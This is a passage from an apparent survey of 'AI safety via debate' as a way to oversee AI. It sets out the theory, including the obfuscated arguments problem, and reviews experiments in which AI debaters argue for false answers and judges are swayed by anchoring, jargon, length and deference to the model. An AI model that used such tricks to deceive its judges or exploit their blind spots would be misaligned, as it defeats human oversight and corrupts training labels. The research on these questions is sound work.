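The defender breaks the conclusion into three claims: staff counted falls in the same way before and after the change, the number of falls went down, and nothing else changed that could explain the drop. Each claim has to hold at all 20 hospitals and rests on five passages in the report for each hospital, which makes 300 passages in total. At each stage, the challenger picks one part to dispute, and the defender breaks that part down further.

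| Claim in dispute | Passages it rests on |
|---|---|
| The report supports its conclusion | 300 |
| All 20 hospitals counted falls in the same way before and after | 100 |
| Hospital 14 counted falls in the same way before and after | 5 |
| Page 412 gives the same definition of a fall for both years | 1 |

The judge turns to page 412 and finds that hospital 14 counted every fall in the first year but only falls that caused an injury in the second, so the challenger wins. The judge has read one passage and checked three short steps of reasoning, such as whether the three claims together would establish the conclusion. If the report had been sound, the defender could have supported whichever part the challenger disputed.

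Inconsistent counting at one hospital might not ruin a real study, but the defender claimed that all 20 counted consistently and is held to that claim. Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find this rule unnatural, because a debater who loses one point may have made another that sounds more convincing. The defender could have made a safer claim, such as that the conclusion holds as long as 15 of the hospitals counted consistently.

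### The assumption that lies are harder to defend

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, they hope that debaters who use the best arguments available will both try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

The claim is plausible because an argument for a false conclusion needs at least one false step, and the challenger can win by refuting any one of the steps the defender relies on. In an informal game run by Irving and colleagues, two people argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could not see the photograph. If the honest player points out the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but then has to explain why there is no green above or below it. The researchers found lying extremely difficult when the players knew how to play.

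But the honest side can lose. As *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science. The lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest expert never realised the judge had misunderstood.

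In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that the method also requires two equally capable systems and an incentive for one of them to be truthful. Using copies of one model meets the first condition but does not guarantee the second. Irving and colleagues also worry that training could cycle: once both debaters are honest, they may lose the skill of exposing lies, which would make lying a winning strategy again.

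### What the complexity theorem proves

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, to find out how far debate could in principle expand the range of questions a judge can answer. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The questions that such a program can answer alone form the class P. If someone gives it a proposed solution to check, it can settle questions in a class called NP, which includes large sudoku puzzles because a completed grid is easy to check.

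A debate adds objections, replies to objections, and so on. The answer to question q is yes if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, the defender has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁ by the challenger, the defender has a further statement x₂, and so on, until H accepts. A forced win in chess has the same structure. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

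Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose the defender claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. The defender has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and claims 97 below 512 and 76 from 512 upwards. The judge checks that these add up to 173, and the challenger disputes the second figure, which should be 75. They keep halving the disputed range until, after ten halvings in total, a single number is left, say 731, which the defender has to claim is prime. The judge finds that it is 17 × 43, and the defender loses. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, far too many for anyone to check, the debate would need only 100 halvings.

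The theorem assumes that the judge is a program designed for the problem, which applies its rule without error however a debater words a statement. For any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge of this kind makes optimal play give the right answer, but a developer can't design a human judge to suit the problem. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. It shows that a weak judge need not limit what strong debaters can establish, but it provides no evidence that people are good enough judges.

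### Debaters with limited computing power

Unlimited computing power is a strong assumption. In the prime-counting debate, the challenger has to know the true count in each half to tell which figure is false, and finding those counts may take far more computation than any real system can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

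In the simplest version, the defender writes out every step of the work, the challenger claims one step is mistaken, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but a person can't read every contract in full to produce a single training label. The debaters predict what a person would say about each passage, and a real person judges only the disputed one, so a longer contract doesn't require more human judgements.

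People also disagree, so a second version treats human judgements as probabilities. Suppose an AI system reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude those with clear flaws. For one study, it estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw. If the challenger disputes this, the judge puts the question to a group of raters, and the defender wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

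The number of raters needed does not depend on the length of the review, but it grows with the square of K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to the individual judgements. K is 1 if a shift of one percentage point in those judgements can move the probability of the final answer by up to one point. The published protocol would then need about 20 million human answers about the disputed step, because it has to estimate the raters' split to within about a sixth of a percentage point. A practical version would have to use a much coarser estimate.

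The 2023 protocols also work only for arguments that people could check in full, given enough time. They assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are a sound standard. Without the restriction to checkable arguments, a dishonest debater may produce an argument whose flaw an equally capable opponent can't find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

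### How many judgements a debate needs

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured the judge's work by how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge has to read, from the input and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays well. If the defender writes out a calculation with m elementary steps, this number is at most

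log₂(m) + 3

For a calculation with m steps, the judge reads log₂(m) bits to learn which step the challenger disputes, and three more for that step's result and its two inputs. This comes to about 23 bits for a million steps and 63 bits for 10¹⁸ steps, which is still very little reading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but by their own formula harder problems can require somewhat more.

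The result again depends on unlimited debaters and concerns mathematical questions that need no human judgement. In the hospital example, the challenger's reference to page 412 corresponds to the first 20 bits. The judge has little work to do because the challenger has already found the flaw.

A challenger that doesn't know where the flaw is can check parts at random. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is enough. In its example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a topic support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random then finds a mistake at least 25% of the time. But if the defender says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could change the result,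 and a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, the defender loses automatically if the argument is too fragile. Li and colleagues measure fragility by giving each part of the argument a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight the whole argument can have under this rule is called the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. If the claim is false and the challenger picks parts in proportion to their weights, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding an error. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, ρ is about 4. For a claim that requires 20 hospitals all to have counted consistently, ρ is 20.

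If an argument has d levels, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would give a 95% chance of exposing the false claim. Checking every branch of a three-level argument with 99 parts at each level would take about 970,000 judgements. In the hospital example, all 300 passages have to hold, so a random check might have only a 1 in 300 chance of landing on page 412.

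Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better than ρᵈ if its only information about human judgement comes from requested answers. They count both the answers the judge needs and those the challenger needs while searching for the flaw.

A second debater may be unnecessary if an argument is robust, meaning that a small share of wrong human answers would not change the result. For such cases, Chen, Kalai and Xi designed protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to a judge who makes spot checks. They think developers could often meet the robustness condition by asking several people and taking the majority answer, though that would not remove an error most of them share. An opponent is therefore most useful when the argument is fragile and the opponent can find its weak point.

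### The 2018 image experiment

Language models in 2018 could not hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels of its strokes. The two debaters were search programs that saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel showed.

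| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar not tied to one digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The first column of percentages shows how often the judge recognised the digit without a debate, and the other two show how often the honest debater won. In the last column, an image counted as a win only if the honest debater beat all nine possible lies. The liar did much worse when it had to name a digit at the start, because it could no longer adapt its lie to the pixels already revealed.

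The experiment did not test human judgement or verbal arguments, and the debaters could try out moves on a copy of the judge before playing. The judge's mistakes were fairly scattered when it saw random pixels, but in debate the successful lies were concentrated on a few digits, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest one could not point to a gap where an 8 would have a line. Debate led to fewer errors, but they were more systematic, and a model trained on these verdicts could learn to exploit them.

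### Debate as a test of human labels

Debate can also help researchers test how far to trust the labels people give without it. They can ask judges questions with known answers and compare their choices before and after a debate. Carro and colleagues, for example, found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. If judges move towards the right answer, their first labels reflected gaps or mistakes that arguments can correct. Judges who move away from it are vulnerable to persuasion, which is also a problem in ordinary RLHF.

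When labellers discuss a question, the right answer may lose only because nobody thought of the best argument for it. Strong AI debaters are less likely to miss that argument, so a wrong verdict in their debate is better evidence of a weakness in the judge. Researchers can also repeat a test with more capable debaters. If the honest side wins more often as both sides improve, the claim that debate favours honesty becomes more credible. If the honest side wins less often, the added skill is helping the dishonest side more.

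Irving and colleagues also suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If that opinion still switches sides during the last few statements, the verdict depends on where the debate happened to stop.

Researchers can sometimes test whether debate improves judgements without knowing all the correct answers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions a well-known experiment in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical CVs depending on whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have interviewed, but most people would agree that the name should not affect the decision. Researchers could have judges assess such CVs with and without a debate, and measure whether the debate narrows or widens the gap in how they treat the two groups.

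## Do people judge more accurately after reading an AI debate?

Two experiments in 2022 tested debate-style arguments on people and found no benefit. Later experiments found gains, and the largest came when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. All these experiments used questions with a known answer and compared an argument for the right answer with an argument for a wrong one.

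### Arguments about a story that judges could skim

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for answers to questions about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The writers wrote an argument for each answer, supported by one to three quotations, and earned a bonus whenever a judge picked the answer they defended. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and any other material.

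About half of the questions had a wrong answer that met both of the researchers' tests for being tempting. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Judges were also 1.2 percentage points more likely to pick an answer for every ten extra words in the argument for it.

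In this first experiment, the two arguments did not respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes per decision. They kept the 16 judges who had done best in a pilot and let them abstain when unsure. With the story and quotations alone, judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5%. With arguments and counter-arguments as well, they chose the right answer 72.2% of the time and the wrong one 20.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers changed the scoring so that judges should answer only if they were at least 75% sure, judges chose the wrong answer almost as often with arguments (13.3%) as without them (13.7%).

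The comparison groups in these experiments already had the quotations that the writers had picked to support each answer. The experiments therefore tested what arguments add once a judge has the best evidence, but not whether debate is a good way to find that evidence.

### When only the debaters can read the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions from the same collection but hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was and either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. The judge's score was

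log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge continued. Giving the right answer 80% scores −0.32 before the penalty, but giving it only 5% scores −4.32, so judges did best by reporting their honest degree of belief.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer chosen at random, and so argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers attributed 52% of the errors in consultancy to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to point out. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, and in 33% the judge had ended the debate too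 early. Better debaters and more practice for judges might prevent many of these errors.

Michael and colleagues started collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June, which weakens the comparison. When they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate's advantage disappeared, and judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. They suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving for an opponent to matter.

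AI debaters did help human judges in a larger experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). For each turn, a newer version of GPT-4 wrote 16 arguments, and a model without access to the story selected the most persuasive. The judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In earlier research, people who could read the whole story scored 89% on questions of this kind. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations.

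Khan and colleagues also varied the debaters' skill, using language models as judges. The judge found the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive, because skill helped the honest side more. In consultancy, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. This supports the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute, at least when the honest side can quote from a text that nobody disputes.

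### What the hidden story contributes

Hiding the story from the judge is a simple way to make the judge weaker than the debaters. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so almost everything the judge knew at the end came from the debaters. Because the software verified the quotations, neither debater could dispute that they were in the story. The debaters searched the story for the judge, and each had a reason to quote what the other left out because they wanted opposite verdicts.

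Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story themselves and already had the quotations, so the arguments could add much less. This probably explains much of the difference between the results, but the later experiments also had longer exchanges, more training for judges and no countdown, which may also have contributed.

The gains may not carry over to other kinds of supervision. A programmer checking AI-written code can read every line but has trouble understanding how the lines work together. A labeller comparing two medical answers may have no agreed text for the debaters to quote. Debate might still help these people, but the debaters would have to give explanations or expose bad reasoning, not just point to a decisive sentence.

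### Claims that people already have opinions about

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject people already have opinions about, unlike the plot of an obscure story. The study used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Half of the 68 judges had mainstream views on the pandemic and half had sceptical views. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources that the researchers had given them, and judges could ask questions. The table shows the share of right answers in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

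| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Overall, final accuracy was ten points higher with debate than with consultancy, a statistically significant difference. Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helps mainstream judges most, but it raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Debate's advantage over consultancy looks larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, and a direct test of whether the advantage depended on people's views was inconclusive (p = 0.13). For sceptical judges alone, the advantage could be due to chance. The paper's text gives p = 0.2 and a figure caption gives p < 0.01, but the published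 percentages and sample sizes fit p = 0.2 much better.

The comparison also depends heavily on the adviser being wrong half the time. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of sessions where the adviser defended it, but in only 37% where the adviser defended the wrong one. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% once the adviser was right about 70% of the time, and beat it above that. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. It is a fair test for questions where nobody knows how often the model is right, but a poor guide to whether people should consult a chatbot that is usually correct.

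One-sided advice is risky because people can't easily tell good advice from bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people had little confidence in their own answer, language models were equally persuasive arguing for truths and for falsehoods. Arguments for a falsehood were less successful with people who were already confident of the truth. But confidence was a weak safeguard, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

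Judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, but less so after debate. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

### Unfamiliar science, with nothing to quote

In their October 2026 study of 507 people, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 debate from their own knowledge, without hidden text or reference sources. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments, with ten questions on each. One question concerned US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned them and so held back an existing market. The false statement was that the government funded exploratory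 research and then lost interest because such flights were not viable.

Each participant first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, sometimes by removing participants at random. Participants then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading three rounds of argument, with up to 100 words per turn, they chose again. No participant judged more than one debate.

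The table gives results for five groups totaling 493 people. The last two groups later discussed the question, and their figures here are from before that discussion.

| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser (consultancy) | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
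| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |
| Read a debate before talking to other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 56 | 66 |
| Read a debate before talking to two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 63 | 71 |

The headline result is the debate group's rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which remained significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). But this group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more wrong answers to correct. It finished only 8.9 points above the consultancy group, and the published counts give that difference a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to +24 points.

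Combining the three groups that read a debate and then answered the same question again gives a better estimate of the gain. Of these 324 people, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% afterwards, an increase of about 10 points rather than 16. Even with this larger group, debate's advantage over consultancy in final accuracy could be due to chance, mainly because only 80 people took part in consultancy. The conditions were also separate experiments with different average pay (£11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the first debate group), which may have affected how carefully people read.

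The clearest difference was among people who started with the right answer, 44% of whom abandoned it in consultancy, compared with 16% in the three debate groups. Among people who started with the wrong answer, 41% switched to the right one in consultancy and 35% after a debate. Rahman and colleagues also found that, at every level of initial confidence, fewer judges lost a right answer after debate than after consultancy, but the rates at which judges corrected a wrong answer did not differ significantly. A lone adviser can correct people's mistakes when it is right, so the main benefit of adding an opponent is to stop a wrong adviser from talking people out of a right answer.

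People with a wrong general belief improved most. In the first debate group, their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while that of people with a right general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. However, people with a wrong general belief were still wrong more often than right in every condition. The overall accuracy of about 58% therefore depends on the researchers' decision to recruit the two kinds of people in similar numbers, and would probably have been higher with better-informed labellers.

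### Confidence and related questions

Confidence rose most in consultancy, by 16 points, although accuracy did not improve. Confidence tracked accuracy more closely after a debate. In a pool of people who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who reported a confidence of at least 75. A developer could train only on the confident verdicts, but raising the threshold to 85 left just 27.6% of the verdicts and improved accuracy only to 75.0%. People who were unsure before the debate seemed to gain slightly more from it than people who were confident, but the difference was not statistically significant.

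Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they learned to a different question on the same topic. For example, after a debate on US policy in the 1970s, a participant might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. On these new questions, 58.4% of people answered correctly, close to the 57.6% who correctly answered the question under debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. The evidence is weak, because 58.4% is not reliably better than guessing, and the true difference between the groups could be as large as 15 points. The task also made transfer fairly easy, because the researchers had told the debaters to keep every argument consistent with the general belief behind it. A reader who learned that Concorde had carried passengers could therefore work out the answer about the crash.

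### Several judges for one debate

Combining several people's verdicts might correct some of the errors that remain after a debate. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but had never met, and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

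These gains of nearly 20 points come mostly from the debate rather than the vote. In a similar pool, 61.3% of individuals were right after a debate, so simple voting added about one point and weighting votes by confidence added about four. If three judges who are each right 61.3% of the time made independent errors, their majority would be right 66.6% of the time. The shortfall could be because people who read the same misleading argument tend to make the same mistake, but with 72 groups it could also be chance. Weighted voting was right in just two more groups than simple voting.

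Discussing the debate did not make people more accurate. The 127 people in the human discussion condition met in text chatrooms, usually for less than ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Six people switched from a wrong answer to the right one and seven did the opposite, so accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence still rose by five points. Participants had all read the same debate on an unfamiliar subject and were not allowed to look anything up, so they probably had few new facts to offer each other. In the Buenos Aires auditorium, by contrast, people came to the discussion knowing different things.

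In the last condition, each person talked to two language models that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference of three people out of 105 that could easily be chance.

### Why model judges did not show the same gains

Since models would have to judge most debates in training, Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight of them.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
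|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Seven of the eight models were more accurate than the average person even after the debate, although the paper's title contrasts humans, who correct their judgements, with weaker models, which don't. These seven already knew most of the answers, so a debate could add little and could still mislead them. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, model judges could not know the story, and debate raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%.

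The three small models at the bottom of the table also favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. A developer could reduce this bias by showing the model each debate in both orders and discarding verdicts that change.

To study judges who start out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to compare with those for people because the models were told to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate contained strong reasons to. A model that didn't change its answer may only have been following the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o similar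 instructions, along with demographic details, and it reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for their human judges.

### Do wrong answers win in panels of identical models?

The most surprising result came from panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies that discussed a debate. In panels of three, a judge who was alone with the right answer switched more often than a judge who was alone with the wrong answer. The same happened in panels of seven, where the lone correct judge switched 16.5% of the time and the lone incorrect judge 8.6%. The judges given the right answer switched more often even though they were more confident on average. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive when both sides have equal abilities, which would contradict the main assumption behind debate.

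The evidence for this is weak. In three-judge panels, the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.22). The researchers also suggest that judges instructed to hold a false belief may have committed to it more firmly, in which case the result reflects the instructions rather than the persuasiveness of falsehoods.

Requiring these panels to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, and these made up 4.1% of the total, so the scoring rule could explain most of the drop. In mixed panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic profiles, so it isn't clear whether the different models or the different profiles made the discussion more useful.

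### When debate has helped people

Debate has helped judges most when debaters could use quotations to prove relevant facts that the judge didn't know. It has also helped, though less, when debaters had only reference sources or their own knowledge. Its advantage over a single adviser is most convincing when that adviser is as likely to be wrong as right. Debate had no measurable benefit when judges already had the best quotations and could look through the text, or when GPT-4 argued in place of skilled human debaters.

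None of the studies tested people on long chains of reasoning, where debate should in theory save judges the most time. Carro and colleagues note that their questions were difficult because the facts were unfamiliar, not because the reasoning was complex. The AI debaters also hadn't been trained against human judges. Such training might have taught them to exploit people's blind spots and prior beliefs.

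In the ibuprofen example, a debate would probably help a labeller who doesn't know how the two drugs interact, especially if a debater could quote a leaflet she trusts. But in all these experiments one of the two answers was wrong, so they can't show how a debate affects the weight a labeller gives to length, tone and caution.

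## Which judge errors survive a debate, and can the rules be repaired?

The theory of debate assumes that judges have little time and knowledge but never make mistakes, as Irving and colleagues acknowledged when they proposed it. Real judges make mistakes, and a debater trained to win has a reason to learn which ones. An honest opponent can correct some of these mistakes by supplying a missing fact or quotation. Others survive because the judge doesn't recognise a flaw in an argument, or because the opponent can't find it either.

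### Four tricks of style

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested whether style alone can change a verdict. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. For each story, the researchers wrote one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a stylistic trick, for a total of 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate, without seeing the story, and chose which suspect was guilty.

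| Technique | What the manipulated side did | Shift towards that side | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Rearranged its points so that early information would dominate | 9.2 points | 0.105 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 points | 0.201 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 points | 0.201 |
| Length | Wrote more and added a supporting reason | 11.1 points | 0.052 |
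| All four combined | | 8.6 points | 0.002 |

The combined shift has a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. If a plain debate would split judges evenly, a side that used one of the tricks would win 58.6% of the verdicts instead of 50%. The tricks helped both honest and dishonest debaters, so they don't favour liars in particular. But a developer who trains on these verdicts would reward style as well as truth.

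No single technique had a significant effect, because at most 80 people saw each one. A developer therefore can't use the study to decide which technique to ban. The result for length is also hard to interpret, since some judges may have responded to the extra reason rather than the extra words.

Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six language models in the intended direction and no model's verdict in the other. The 8.6 points are therefore not an estimate of the effect of jargon or length in an ordinary debate. But training would select arguments in a similar way and far more thoroughly, because it reinforces whatever wins, even if the advantage is small. A debater using a trick that adds 8.6 points would win 586 of 1,000 debates against an otherwise equal opponent.

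The experiment also left out debate's main defence, the opponent's chance to reply. The researchers rewrote the manipulated side's accusation and rebuttal but kept the other side's original words, so nobody in the debate could object that an argument was a false dilemma or that a long speech had added little. The results show that judges often fail to discount such tricks unaided, but not whether the tricks would still work if an opponent pointed them out.

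Pointing them out might help. The 88 people who later identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had just rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is larger than the effect of any trick. But the same side always spoke first in a given story, so the gap may be due to two of the stories being easier.

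Liu and colleagues also suggest giving judges a checklist that covers the evidence, the logic and the replies to counter-arguments. Among the people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But physical evidence may just happen to be what identifies the culprit in these stories. Nobody has tested whether a checklist would improve verdicts on debates like these.

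### When the judge already trusts the model

These judges did not know the AI system's own answer about which suspect was guilty. Labellers often do know the model's answer, because they are checking it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people in this position and told them that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered more questions correctly than either people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues first re-analysed 399 of these attempts, all on factual questions. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none.

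This pattern fits a strategy of answering the questions you know and copying the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers, and the model is right on 60% of all questions, including 60% of those the person can't answer. Together they score 40% + 0.6 × 60% = 76%, even though the person hasn't caught any of the model's mistakes. Once the model correctly answers every question the person can, the pair no longer outscores the model alone. The re-analysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, since they may have asked more about harder questions.

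Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants' existing knowledge would help little. They gave each of 192 people four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

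Participants were right 55% of the time before any help. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%. Either group would have scored 75% by copying the model every time.

Reading arguments for both answers did make people defer less to the model. According to the extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), talking to the model typically raised the odds people assigned to its answer about fivefold if they had not read the arguments and threefold if they had. People who had read the arguments were also more accurate on questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001), with no detectable loss of accuracy on the others. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

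Even with this help, people seldom overruled the model correctly. Across both groups, they found the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, people had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

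In the main experiment, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. On the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions in its lists would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

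Participants were more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no objection should raise confidence much only if the search would probably have turned one up had the answer been wrong. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and a layperson's search finds nothing against a right answer 95% of the time and nothing against a wrong one 80% of the time. Finding nothing should then raise her confidence from 75% to only 0.7125 / (0.7125 + 0.2), or 78%.

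A debate could give such a labeller the objection her own search missed. But if she knows or can guess which answer the model prefers, she may favour that side before either debater has spoken. Hiding the preferred answer would help only if she can't guess it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method did better than people who consulted a leading model that had chosen its own answer. They had not tested longer debates, and they caution that their results are weak evidence about stronger methods.

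### A word with two meanings

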